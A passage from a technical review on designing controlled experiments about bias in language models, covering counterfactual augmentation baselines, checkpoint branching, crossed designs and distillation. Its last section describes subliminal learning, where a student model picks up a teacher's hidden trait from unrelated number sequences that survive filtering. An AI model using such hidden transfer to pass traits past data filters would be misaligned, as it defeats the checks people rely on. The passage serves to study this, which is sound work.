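Researchers need a better baseline to remove the confounds that repetition leaves in place, and they can create one in two main ways. They can train two models from random weights on the same text, edited for one model and unedited for the other. Or they can continue training two copies of a single checkpoint, one on edited text and the other on unedited text. Training from scratch tests an intervention over all of pretraining, while branching from a checkpoint takes far less compute.

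### Training from scratch with a corpus of fixed size

In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained FairBERTa, a version of the language model RoBERTa, on text in which the gender, race or age of the people mentioned had been changed at random. A second model, the perturber, made these changes after being trained on 98,583 passages that crowdworkers had rewritten by hand. For each 256-token chunk, the procedure selected one word that referred to a demographic group and one new attribute, and the perturber rewrote the chunk to match. For example, "women like shopping" could become "men like shopping".

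Qian and colleagues replaced original passages with the altered ones instead of keeping both, so that the corpus stayed the same size and they could make a direct comparison with RoBERTa. For the experiment on 16 GB of books and Wikipedia articles, they trained both FairBERTa and RoBERTa themselves. For the experiment on RoBERTa's full 160 GB corpus, they trained only FairBERTa and compared it with the RoBERTa model that its developers had released in 2019.

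| Score | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | Released RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, gender (lower is better) | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| HolisticBias, race (lower is better) | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| HolisticBias, age (lower is better) | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| Embedding tests with a significant association, % (lower is better) | 53.5 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 36.7 |
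| CrowS-Pairs, gender (nearer 50) | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (nearer 50) | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs, age (nearer 50) | 50.6 | 63.2 | 66.7 | 63.2 |

HolisticBias puts many descriptions of people into template sentences. Its score is the percentage of pairs of descriptions that the model treats significantly differently.

With the matched baseline, perturbing the text lowered the HolisticBias gender score by 16.2 points. At 160 GB, the score fell by only 4.9 points. The method may work less well on a larger corpus, but the baseline also changed, from a model Qian and colleagues trained to one from another team. Separating the two explanations would require a second 160 GB run on unedited text.

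In the last row, the choice of baseline reverses the result. FairBERTa scored 63.2 on the age sentences at both sizes, but the method seems to have increased bias by 12.6 points against the 16 GB baseline and reduced it by 3.5 against the released RoBERTa. CrowS-Pairs has only 87 pairs about age, so the two baselines differ by 14 pairs, and each is a single training run. On a slightly revised version of the same category, the ten Pythia runs that differed only in their seed spanned 11 points. The age result is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

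Even the 16 GB comparison is slightly confounded, because the perturber changes more than the demographic group. In a passage that began "i would be eleven years old in march", it changed the age but also capitalised "I" and "March". Trhlik and colleagues, who later used the same perturber on a much smaller corpus, saw a slight gain in language ability and suggested that the rewriting might have improved the word order of badly written sentences. A control could have run the text through the perturber with each person's original gender, race or age as the target, which would have kept the incidental corrections without the intervention.

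### Training from scratch when the corpus grows

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) usually adds sentences, which makes it harder to match the training data. Trhlik and colleagues' 2026 study of compact models used a corpus of 100 million words, including child-directed speech, children's books and Wikipedia. Adding the swapped sentences enlarged it by about 59%.

They compared all models over the same 140,000 training steps, which is about 20 passes through the original corpus but only about 12.6 through the enlarged one. To test whether the larger corpus size itself had an effect, they trained another model on the original text plus unchanged duplicates of randomly chosen sentences, as many as had been added to the enlarged corpus.

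The measure of bias is the average of the CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. The untreated model became biased early in training. The CDA model learned some grammar more slowly, but with longer training it came close to the untreated model's language ability, and it was clearly less biased. The model trained on random duplicates lost about as much language ability as the CDA model, but its bias fell only slightly. Most of the reduction in bias therefore came from swapping the words, while the loss in language ability came from enlarging the corpus. Without the duplication control, that loss could easily have been attributed to the swapped sentences.

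The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may partly explain the lost ability. The settings specify 20 passes through the data. If the runs on enlarged corpora kept this setting, and their learning rate fell gradually over the whole run, they were only about 63% of the way through their schedule at step 140,000. The duplication control would share this problem with the CDA model, so comparing the two would still be fair.

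CDA duplicates only sentences with gendered words, so unlike the random-duplication control, it also makes text about men and women a larger share of the corpus. A closer control would duplicate the same sentences as CDA without swapping the gendered words.

The four seeds mentioned earlier cover only the CDA model, so the slight fall in bias with random duplicates could be chance.

They used the same kind of control to test whether toxic text causes bias. Deleting all toxic or hateful sentences (3.39% of the corpus) reduced bias significantly and slightly weakened language ability. Deleting an equal number of harmless sentences weakened language ability just as much but reduced bias less. When a large language model rewrote the toxic sentences instead, bias fell surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting introduced that model's own style and biases.

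### Branching both models from one checkpoint

Biderman and colleagues gave an early example of the other strategy in their 2023 paper introducing the Pythia models. They swapped masculine and feminine pronouns in text used late in pretraining and found that this reduced gender bias. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) found the same result with the newer OLMo 2 models and at much earlier points in pretraining.

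Nadkarni and colleagues measured bias with WinoBias, a set of sentence pairs such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". The model has to identify which profession the pronoun refers to. They selected pairs where the model was right about the stereotypical version and wrong about the other. They then returned to an earlier checkpoint, found the documents mentioning those professions that came next in training, and changed every stereotypical pronoun in them to the opposite gender.

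| Model | Stereotype | Steps retrained | Selected pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Male professions | 5,500 to 6,000 | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Female professions | 5,500 to 6,000 | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Male professions | 2,000 to 2,150 | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Female professions | 2,000 to 2,150 | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

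For comparison, they retrained the same checkpoints over the same steps on the original text, and ran each version three times. In all four cases, the model trained on swapped pronouns had a smaller gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, even though the swaps changed less than 1% of the tokens. The reduction was larger in the smaller model, which was also more biased to begin with.

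These experiments cover only 150 or 500 steps near the start of pretraining, so they don't show whether the effect would last. The smallest uses 18 pairs, so a single answer changes accuracy by more than five points. The swap also changed how often "he" and "she" occurred overall, so it is unclear whether the effect depended on the pronouns being near the professions. Swapping pronouns in an equal number of unrelated documents would test this.

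### What has to stay the same after the branch

A checkpoint's weights are not enough to resume training exactly. Nadkarni and colleagues also kept the optimiser state, the learning-rate schedule and the order of the documents.

The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in a weight. Most language models use a variant of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight. If g is the current gradient, then

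m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

and the weight changes by −η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε). Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, ε is a tiny constant, and the hats mark a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. If a researcher loads the weights but not the averages, the corrected values on the first step are simply g and g². The fraction is then almost exactly 1 or −1, and every weight moves by the full learning rate however small its gradient is. With the saved averages, a weight whose recent gradients mostly cancelled out would barely move. Resetting the optimiser therefore gives the model a jolt that has nothing to do with pronouns.

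The learning rate usually rises at the start of pretraining and then falls. The same edited text has a larger effect when the rate is high. A high rate also keeps the weights fluctuating, while a falling rate lets them settle, and this settling alone can change a bias score. Both copies of the starting checkpoint should therefore follow the schedule the original run would have followed.

In the speech-recognition study described earlier, document order seemed to account for most of the seed's effect on one fairness score. Keeping the order the same for both copies therefore cancels more of the chance variation when they are compared. Swapping pronouns hardly changes a document's length. In related experiments, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced whole documents. To keep the surrounding text in place, they used replacements with exactly the same number of tokens for more than 96% of these documents.

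### Why identical runs still differ

Repeated runs gave different results even with everything held constant. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to noise from splitting the training across several graphics processors. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total of many numbers depends slightly on the order of adding them, and processors working in parallel don't always combine their results in the same order. The differences are tiny at first but can grow, because each training step builds on the last.

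In their experiments on factual knowledge, they selected exam-style questions that a checkpoint had just learned to answer correctly, then retrained from the previous checkpoint on the same data in the same order. On average, the new models answered only 78.0% to 89.8% of these questions correctly, depending on the test and model size.

Part of this loss is regression to the mean caused by the selection. Some of the original correct answers were lucky, and a repeat is unlikely to be lucky on the same questions. The same effect applies to the pronoun experiment, which selected pairs where the model got the stereotypical sentence right and the other one wrong, so the gap started at its maximum. Any repeat would probably narrow that gap, even without an intervention. Comparing with the original checkpoint would have attributed this narrowing to the pronoun swap. The experiment avoided this by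 comparing with models retrained on the original text.

### Continuing on unmodified text

Most researchers who branch from a checkpoint start from a finished public model instead of one partway through pretraining. They continue training it on CDA text and compare the result with the model they downloaded. The difference in scores therefore includes the effects of both further training and swapping the words.

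Further training can change a bias score in several ways. The extra steps may strengthen or weaken associations the model already has. The new text may come from a different source than the original corpus, and sources differ in how they portray men and women. Qian and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the gendered sentences in Wikipedia refer to men, so training on more Wikipedia could affect gender bias even without any swaps. The learning rate is usually very low by the end of pretraining, so researchers have to raise it for the model to learn much from the new text, and raising it may disturb what the model learned before.

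A simple control is to train a second copy of the checkpoint on the unedited text for the same number of steps, with the same learning rate and optimiser settings. If the counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) corpus contains both the original and the swapped sentences, the control corpus should contain each original sentence twice. The control roughly doubles the compute for the intervention, but the intervention usually takes much less compute than pretraining. The MultiBERTs study of CDA used 25 seeds but had no such control.

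In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether stronger dropout reduces gender bias in BERT Large. They trained the public model for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia and tried the values 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 for each of two dropout settings. The public model already used 0.10 for both, so one of the nine possible combinations is a control with further training and no intervention. They probably ran it but did not report it. Their table compares the best combination only with the public model. The correlation between the model's coreference decisions and US employment statistics fell from 0.37 to 0.10, but some of this drop may be due to the further training or to choosing the best of several runs.

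Another of their experiments does include something close to an unmodified-text control. They continued training BERT Large for 100,000 steps on Wikipedia text and copies of it in which they had replaced first names starting with A to M. Depending on the run, the new name had the same gender as the old one, the opposite gender or a random gender. They then applied DisCo, which Delobelle and Berendt later modified. DisCo counts the words that a model suggests significantly more often for one gender than for the other, so lower scores are better.

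| Test | Public model | Same-gender names | Opposite-gender names | Random-gender names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names from A to M | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names from N to Z | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Nouns such as "the poetess" | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Same-gender replacement is a control. The model gets the extra training steps, the Wikipedia text and the new names, but nobody in the text changes gender. For names from A to M, the score still fell by 1.4 points, about half of the 2.7-point fall with random-gender names. A researcher who compared the random-gender model only with the public model would have attributed the whole 2.7-point fall to mixing the genders.

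Webster and colleagues conclude that random replacement works best because it weakens the link between a sentence's context and gender. This doesn't explain why opposite-gender replacement did no better than the placebo on names from A to M. Opposite-gender replacement adds an opposite-gender copy of each sentence, which balances the two genders exactly, while random replacement leaves about three quarters of the names with their original gender. If balance were what mattered, opposite-gender replacement should have worked best. Each column seems to come from a single training run, so the ranking may be partly due to chance.

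### Continued training and training from scratch

While developing their main CDA experiments, Webster and colleagues tried both continuing to train public models on the swapped sentences alone and training new models from scratch on the original and swapped sentences together. Continued training changed the bias scores more, but it sometimes over-corrected. Some correlations became negative, which means that the model now linked professions with the gender that is less common in them according to the statistics.

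Training from scratch gave less extreme results. The table shows the average correlation with employment statistics for two tasks; a correlation of zero is ideal. In the similarity task, the model judges whether "A man is walking" or "A woman is walking" is closer in meaning to a sentence such as "A nurse is walking". The error figures are standard deviations over five fine-tuning runs.

| Model | Task | Public model | CDA from scratch |
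|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large | Coreference | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.08 |
| BERT Large | Similarity | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.06 ± 0.21 |
| ALBERT Large | Coreference | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.12 ± 0.12 |
| ALBERT Large | Similarity | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |

The training data changed along with the starting point, so we can't conclude that continued training causes over-correction. If most nurses in the original text are women, most nurses in the swapped sentences are men. A model trained only on swapped sentences is likely to reverse its association, whereas one trained on both versions sees equal numbers of male and female nurses. The MultiBERTs study used the same randomly swapped text for both strategies and found no significant difference between them, and the average correlation stayed positive for both. The choice of text is therefore the more likely cause of over-correction, although the starting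 point may affect how quickly it happens.

A fuller experiment would have trained four models, using each kind of text to train one model from scratch and another from the public checkpoint. It would also have needed new untreated models as baselines, because the public BERT Large is a single run from another project and the error figures don't include variation between pretraining runs. In the MultiBERTs study, a similar coreference score had a standard deviation of 0.11 across pretraining seeds, so BERT's fall from 0.37 to 0.25 could easily be chance. The fall of 0.50 on the similarity task is much harder to explain by chance.

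### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, researchers combine every version of one factor with every version of another. This lets them estimate the effect of each factor separately and check whether one changes the effect of the other.

In their 2025 study of cognitive biases, Itzhak and colleagues used such a design to separate the effect of pretraining from that of instruction data. The released instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B was fine-tuned on the Tulu-2 dataset, and that of T5-11B on Flan. These versions differ in some of their biases, but comparing them can't show whether the cause is the pretrained model or the instruction data. They therefore fine-tuned each pretrained model on both datasets. They cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2, so that the amount of instruction data would not be another confound.

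The test is clearest for biases on which the two released versions had opposite signs. Each score compares answers to a neutral prompt with answers to one designed to trigger the bias. Zero means no effect, and a negative score means the reverse of the human tendency. For the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.13 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.17. For one form of belief bias, judging an argument's validity partly by how plausible its conclusion is, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. Exchanging the datasets should have exchanged the signs if the instruction data had caused these differences, but most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive.

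Instruction data still had some influence. Itzhak and colleagues compared the models by their scores on thousands of individual scenarios. Grouping the models by instruction dataset gave a silhouette score of 0.034, which was significantly better than chance. Grouping them by pretrained model gave 0.066, so the pretrained model again mattered more.

In the FairBERTa study, Qian and colleagues used a crossed design to test a bias intervention, fine-tuning RoBERTa and FairBERTa each on ordinary data and on perturbed data. They measured the percentage of a model's answers that changed when the perturber altered the people in the test questions. The table gives the average over five language tasks, and lower is better.

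| Pretrained model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Perturbed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 4.75 | 4.08 |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 4.25 | 3.39 |
| Released RoBERTa, 160 GB | 4.66 | 3.23 |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 3.57 | 3.19 |

At 16 GB, perturbing the pretraining text lowered the score by 0.50 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 0.69 with perturbed fine-tuning. The effects of the two interventions roughly add up, as Qian and colleagues say. At 160 GB, the figures are 1.09 and 0.04, so perturbing the pretraining text made almost no difference once the fine-tuning data was perturbed. The unmatched baseline at 160 GB makes this result harder to interpret, and the test favours the method somewhat because the same perturber produced the training text and the test questions. Still, a study that tried only one kind of fine-tuning would have given a misleading picture of the pretraining intervention's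 effect.

The simplest crossed design for a single intervention uses two starting checkpoints, each with and without the intervention. The scores of the resulting four models are enough to calculate the interaction defined earlier.

### Whether a matched result carries over

Even a perfectly matched experiment tests an intervention only on particular models and text. Trhlik and colleagues offer some evidence that results carry over from small models to larger ones. They applied about eight debiasing methods to BERT and to already-trained compact models, then compared the resulting changes in bias and language ability. The correlation with the changes in BERT was 0.981 for the compact model that took the least compute to train and 0.796 for one trained for much longer. These are canonical correlations, which weight the two kinds of change to give the highest possible value, and they tend to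 be high with so few methods.

Webster and colleagues found that stronger dropout lowered BERT Large's DisCo score for names from 3.4 to 0.7, but adding dropout to ALBERT Large raised its score from 3.1 to 3.9. Dropout helped both models on coreference.

In a broader test, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026, *When Debiasing Backfires*) edited Wikipedia in three ways: removing stereotypical sentences about a group, removing every sentence that mentioned the group, or swapping references to two groups. They trained TinyBERT (14 million weights) and GPT-2 on the edited text, both from scratch and starting from an already trained model. They used all of Wikipedia or 5% of it, but left out GPT-2 trained from scratch on 5% because its training did not converge.

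The next table shows StereoSet scores for one intervention, swapping male and female references. Each cell gives the score without the intervention, then the score with it. A score of 50 is ideal.

| Model and training | Women | Men | White people | Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, from scratch, all text | 51.53 → 49.60 | 51.80 → 49.59 | 53.43 → 55.84 | 60.19 → 57.76 |
| TinyBERT, from scratch, 5% | 51.73 → 46.55 | 48.10 → 50.54 | 53.84 → 52.06 | 56.57 → 56.53 |
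| TinyBERT, continued, all text | 53.08 → 50.09 | 51.48 → 49.13 | 54.17 → 53.42 | 56.53 → 55.29 |
| TinyBERT, continued, 5% | 52.93 → 52.38 | 51.73 → 51.17 | 54.95 → 56.24 | 58.82 → 57.67 |
| GPT-2, from scratch, all text | 56.27 → 52.91 | 56.97 → 55.42 | 54.14 → 53.91 | 60.27 → 59.13 |
| GPT-2, continued, all text | 61.08 → 58.26 | 63.21 → 62.66 | 57.37 → 57.58 | 60.32 → 62.70 |
| GPT-2, continued, 5% | 62.09 → 60.01 | 62.41 → 60.09 | 57.11 → 56.10 | 65.08 → 66.31 |

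The intended effect carried over fairly well. The scores for women and men moved closer to 50 in 13 of 14 cases, and the other case over-corrected. The size of the effect varied, and where the score for women improved, it moved between 0.55 and 3.36 points closer to 50.

The effects on other groups had no consistent direction. The score for white people rose in three conditions and fell in four. Zheng and colleagues take such changes as evidence that debiasing one group has unpredictable side effects on others. But they used only one seed, and many of the changes are small. Scores for Christians tend to move in steps of about 1.2 points, which suggests that each step reflects a single test sentence. Unpredictable side effects and ordinary variation between training runs would look much the same in these tables.

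The baselines add to the doubt. On StereoSet, the untreated TinyBERT has a different score in each training condition, so Zheng and colleagues apparently trained a separate baseline for each, although one caption describes the baseline as the released model. On CrowS-Pairs, the untreated TinyBERT has identical scores in all four conditions, which suggests that they used a single model there, and a single model can't match the training in all four conditions.

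The TinyBERT results look as if the baseline was not matched to the treated models. Of the 60 treated models, 58 scored higher than the baseline on religion and 59 scored lower on race, whichever group the intervention targeted. A change this consistent across interventions probably comes from something the treated models share, such as their training on this version of Wikipedia. GPT-2 shows no such pattern, and its CrowS-Pairs baseline does vary with the training condition. Among models trained from scratch on all the text with an intervention aimed at gender or race, TinyBERT's religion scores were 8.6 to 27.6 points above its baseline, while GPT-2's were all within 4.8 points of its baseline.

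Zheng and colleagues also tried one intervention on a larger model, Llama 2 7B. They continued its training on Wikipedia text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned women. The StereoSet score for women fell from 70.72 to 66.30, while the scores for Black people and Christians each rose by about 1.3 points. They compared this model with the original Llama 2, not with a copy trained further on unedited Wikipedia, so the additional training could partly explain any of these changes.

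## Experiments on what distillation does to bias

Even when two models share their training data and starting checkpoint, only one may have been distilled from a teacher. Controlled experiments have found that distillation lowers bias scores in some cases and raises them in others, so a reader cannot assume which way it affects the comparison.

### Why the direction is hard to predict

The simplest mechanism is copying, which *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains with a linear classifier. Suppose the teacher gives an input x the score w·x + b, and the sign of the score decides the class. A student trained on labels learns only which side of the boundary each example is on, and many values of w and b satisfy that. A distilled student has to reproduce the score itself. With enough varied examples, only the teacher's w and b match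 the scores, so the student behaves like the teacher even on inputs unlike its training data.

Large networks also tend to copy their teachers, though less exactly. Ojha and colleagues trained an image classifier on pictures with altered colours, and it gave the same answer before and after a colour change 92.5% of the time. A smaller network trained without a teacher did so 71.3% of the time. When the smaller network was distilled from the classifier using pictures with unaltered colours, its figure rose to 82.1%. The figure was considerably lower when the teacher had not trained on altered colours either, so most of the gain came from the teacher's training on altered colours rather than from distillation in general.

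They also tested whether a student network copies its teacher's bias. Before distillation, the student had been trained on a suitable mix of faces and recognised gender about equally well across seven racial groups. The teacher had the same architecture but was trained on a different mix of faces. It was more accurate overall but relatively poor on one group. After distillation on the student's own data, the student's average accuracy rose, but it improved less on that group. This experiment lacked the control used in the colour experiment, a student distilled from an unbiased teacher, so distillation itself might have caused some of the unevenness.

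Another possibility is that small models rely more on shortcuts. A model with little capacity may learn that "not" usually signals a contradiction, or that nurses are women, because such rules are easy to learn and often right. A distilled student would then be more biased than its teacher because of its size, regardless of what it learned from the teacher.

Distillation could also weaken associations by acting as regularisation, as Delobelle and Berendt suggested for their BERT students. A teacher's softened probabilities are spread across several plausible answers, so a student trained on them may become less confident than one trained on labels alone. All three mechanisms can operate at once, and the net effect depends on the teacher, the sizes of the models and the distillation settings.

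### The same student with and without a teacher

To isolate the effect of distillation, researchers need to compare the student with a model of the same size trained without a teacher. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) made this comparison in *What's Left After Distillation?*, training every model from five random starts. Their tasks included deciding whether a celebrity in a photograph was smiling and recognising toxic posts. The table shows the gaps between groups in percentage points, where lower is better. T is the temperature that softens the teacher's probabilities.

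| Task and gap | Teacher | Student without teacher | Distilled, T = 1 | Distilled, T = 4 | Distilled, T = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, by age: error rates | 4.69 | 6.11 | 6.02 | 5.36 | 5.14 |
| Smiling, by age: positive predictions | 9.41 | 10.60 | 9.97 | 9.38 | 9.01 |
| Toxic posts, by gender: error rates | 1.63 | 4.79 | 4.35 | 3.51 | 1.28 |
| Toxic posts, by race: error rates | 1.13 | 6.41 | 6.18 | 4.13 | 2.99 |

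Distillation narrowed every gap, but only slightly at a temperature of 1. The improvement did not continue at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the teacher's probabilities become almost uniform and carry little information. Two distilled students are therefore better matched if they were distilled at the same temperature.

The teacher was fairer than the unaided student in every row, so copying the teacher could explain much of the improvement. Copying cannot explain why some distilled students ended up fairer than their teachers, and regularisation fits that result better. In the face experiment, the teacher was less fair than the unaided student, and distillation made the student less fair.

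The third row also shows that the choice of baseline determines whether distillation appears to widen or narrow the gap. At T = 4, the distilled student has a gap of 3.51 points, which is more than double the teacher's but about a quarter smaller than the unaided student's. The comparison with the teacher, however, includes the effect of shrinking the model as well as the effect of distillation.

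### Depth, width and initialisation

Hessenthaler, Strubell and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging Fairness and Environmental Sustainability in Natural Language Processing*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested whether distillation, which saves energy because small models take less computation to run, also reduces fairness. They fine-tuned BERT three times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then distilled these three teachers into students of different sizes, and repeated the process for the task of rating how similar two sentences are.

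One of their bias tests used almost two million sentence pairs such as "The physician bought a car" and "The woman bought a car". The correct label is "neutral", because the physician may or may not be a woman. They also used embedding association tests for gender, race, age and illness.

On most of these tests, students with six to twelve layers were often more biased than their teachers, and bias tended to peak at four layers. Students with fewer than four layers were mostly less biased, but their accuracy also fell more steeply. Varying layer width produced broadly similar curves. Hessenthaler and colleagues suggest that weak models rely more on biases in the data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because students with twelve layers were often more biased than their teachers despite being the same size.

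In the main experiment on depth, those students also began from random weights, whereas their teachers began from pretrained BERT. The missing pretraining could account for some of the extra bias. The study included no small models trained without a teacher, so it compares small distilled models with large undistilled ones. Its result is compatible with that of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, whose distilled students were also usually less fair than their teachers at low temperatures.

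To test the effect of initialisation, Hessenthaler and colleagues kept the student at four layers and full width. They copied the teacher's weights into the student's embedding layer alone, into one of its other four layers alone, or into all five. This changed both accuracy and the bias scores, an effect they call "large". They show the effect in graphs, with 90% confidence intervals over three teachers, but give no numerical estimate of its size. The scores were noisy even among the teachers, and some of the change in bias may accompany the change in accuracy.

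Still, the experiment deliberately varies initialisation, which few distillation studies do. It gives good reason to distrust comparisons between students that were initialised differently, such as the English comparison in *Fair Distillation*.

### Ready-made distilled models

Hessenthaler and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing distilled models that other people had trained, since researchers cannot control how those models were made. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, also used such models, and the direction of distillation's effect on bias varied in their results.

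They trained classifiers to rate the sentiment of reviews from 1 to 5, then changed one word in a test sentence. For example, "The conversation with him was irritating" should get the same rating as the version with "her". They compared ordinary BERT models with public distilled ones in English, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. Some models were pretrained on one language. Others were pretrained on many, trained to rate sentiment on English reviews, and then applied directly to the other languages.

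Distilled single-language models tended to have less gender bias than their undistilled versions. Distilled multilingual models had less racial bias but significantly more gender bias in German, Spanish and Chinese. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommend considering distilled models because bias was lower in most of their tests, with an average drop of one point in F1, a measure of accuracy.

The comparison supports that practical advice better than it supports a claim about distillation. Other researchers had already done the distillation when they made the checkpoints, so the sentiment training did not use the teachers. There was also no undistilled control model of the same smaller size. Each condition combined five seeds by majority vote. This makes the result more stable, but it gives only one score per condition and hides the variation in bias between seeds, which the researchers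 had found to be substantial.

### Whether debiasing passes to the student

Cheng and colleagues tested whether debiasing a large model also makes the models distilled from it less biased, so that a developer would need to debias only once. They used eight debiasing methods and five sizes each of BERT, T5 and two kinds of image classifier. They use "bias" to mean reliance on the misleading shortcuts mentioned earlier, also called spurious correlations, which need not involve social groups. In one dataset, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the misleading clue is the background of the photograph. In another, which does involve a social group, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the misleading clue is the person's sex. The two text datasets concern shortcuts such as judging that two questions mean the same because they share words.

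On average, the distilled student's accuracy differed from the teacher's by 5.1 points on ordinary test examples and by 7.3 on difficult ones, where the shortcut fails. Its accuracy differed from that of a student trained without a teacher by only 1.4 and 0.7 points, respectively.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that distillation undermines debiasing, but their control suggests that most of the loss comes from using a smaller model. A student of that size handles the difficult examples about as badly without a teacher. The paper also reports that the gap in accuracy between ordinary and difficult examples differed by 12.7 points between teacher and student. The teacher-student differences in accuracy on the two kinds of example could not produce a difference that large even if they always added up, so the accuracies are safer to rely on.

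The averages do not show how the effect of distillation varies with the relative size of teacher and student. In image classification, the smallest student did better on the difficult group (the one on which the model does worst) when trained without a teacher. Its advantage over the distilled version was 0.5 points when the teacher was the same size, rose to 1.6, 3.3 and 7.5 points with successively larger teachers, then fell to 1.9 with the largest. When teacher and student were the same size, the difference ranged from −0.5 to 2.3 points. A small student may be unable to imitate the scores of a much larger teacher well, so a study should use the same teacher for both students in a comparison.

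The researchers tried three ways to reduce the 7.3-point difference between teacher and student. Better training data reduced it to 5.4 points, and distilling through a series of ever smaller models reduced it to 5.9. Starting the student from the teacher's weights reduced it only to 6.5, an improvement they describe as not significant.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student that starts from the teacher's weights can also pick up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 while studying harmless preferences, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their basic experiment. A prompt describes the teacher as obsessed with cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982", and the student trains on these numbers. The student becomes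 more likely to answer "cats" when asked for its favourite animal.

The effect appeared with several OpenAI models and with Qwen2.5 7B, but mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, which is easiest to follow in a simplified form. Let the student start from weights θ, and let the teacher have weights θ + d, where d is a small change that contains the trait. On any input, their outputs differ by about Jd, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

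d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The overlap is never negative for any input, so even training on numbers tends to move the student towards the trait. This guarantee no longer holds for a student that starts from other weights, because its derivatives are different.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo tested which shared properties are necessary, using small Pythia and OLMo models that had not been trained for conversation. In their closest version of the original experiment, they fine-tuned a teacher to prefer an animal and had it generate numbers. They trained students on these numbers and control students on numbers from the untreated model. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students.

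| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain in those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 |
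| One Pythia, the other OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer was statistically significant in every row, so it does not require shared weights, data order, corpus or architecture, but it was much stronger within a single model. The medians exclude students that did not beat every control, so they overstate the typical gain.

These results are more consistent with the earlier ones than they first appear. Cloud and colleagues found little or no transfer between different models, and Tang and colleagues found a small amount by running thousands of trials and looking for unusually strong cases. Tang and colleagues also used smaller models, and some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

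Some of the signal can pass between models, plausibly because any student can learn that some numbers are more frequent than others. Patterns peculiar to one network may be useful only to a close copy of it. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer within a model in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

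Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, give a similar account in terms of a network's internal activity. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts this activity in a particular direction, and the student learns a closely aligned shift. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it generated numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The shift affects the numbers in ways specific to the model. For instance, a direction extracted from OLMo made the Qwen teacher's numbers harder for OLMo to predict.

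The advantage of a shared model was less clear when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 of the 30 the different teacher had more influence than one built from the student's own base model. Probabilities reveal more than text because they can show that "bear" is slightly more likely than usual even when no animal appears in the training text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss cut the transfer sharply, though not to zero when the two models were the same.

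In a mitigation study, removing stereotyped sentences from the distillation text therefore does not guarantee a student free of the teacher's stereotypes. A student started from its teacher's weights may have copied the association directly and may also respond more strongly to traces of it in apparently neutral text. Part of this is extrapolation, because the traits in these experiments were mostly preferences for animals, with a few for trees and colours, and a student built from half its teacher's layers is not the same model as the teacher. None of the experiments here measured how much social bias passes through filtered text.

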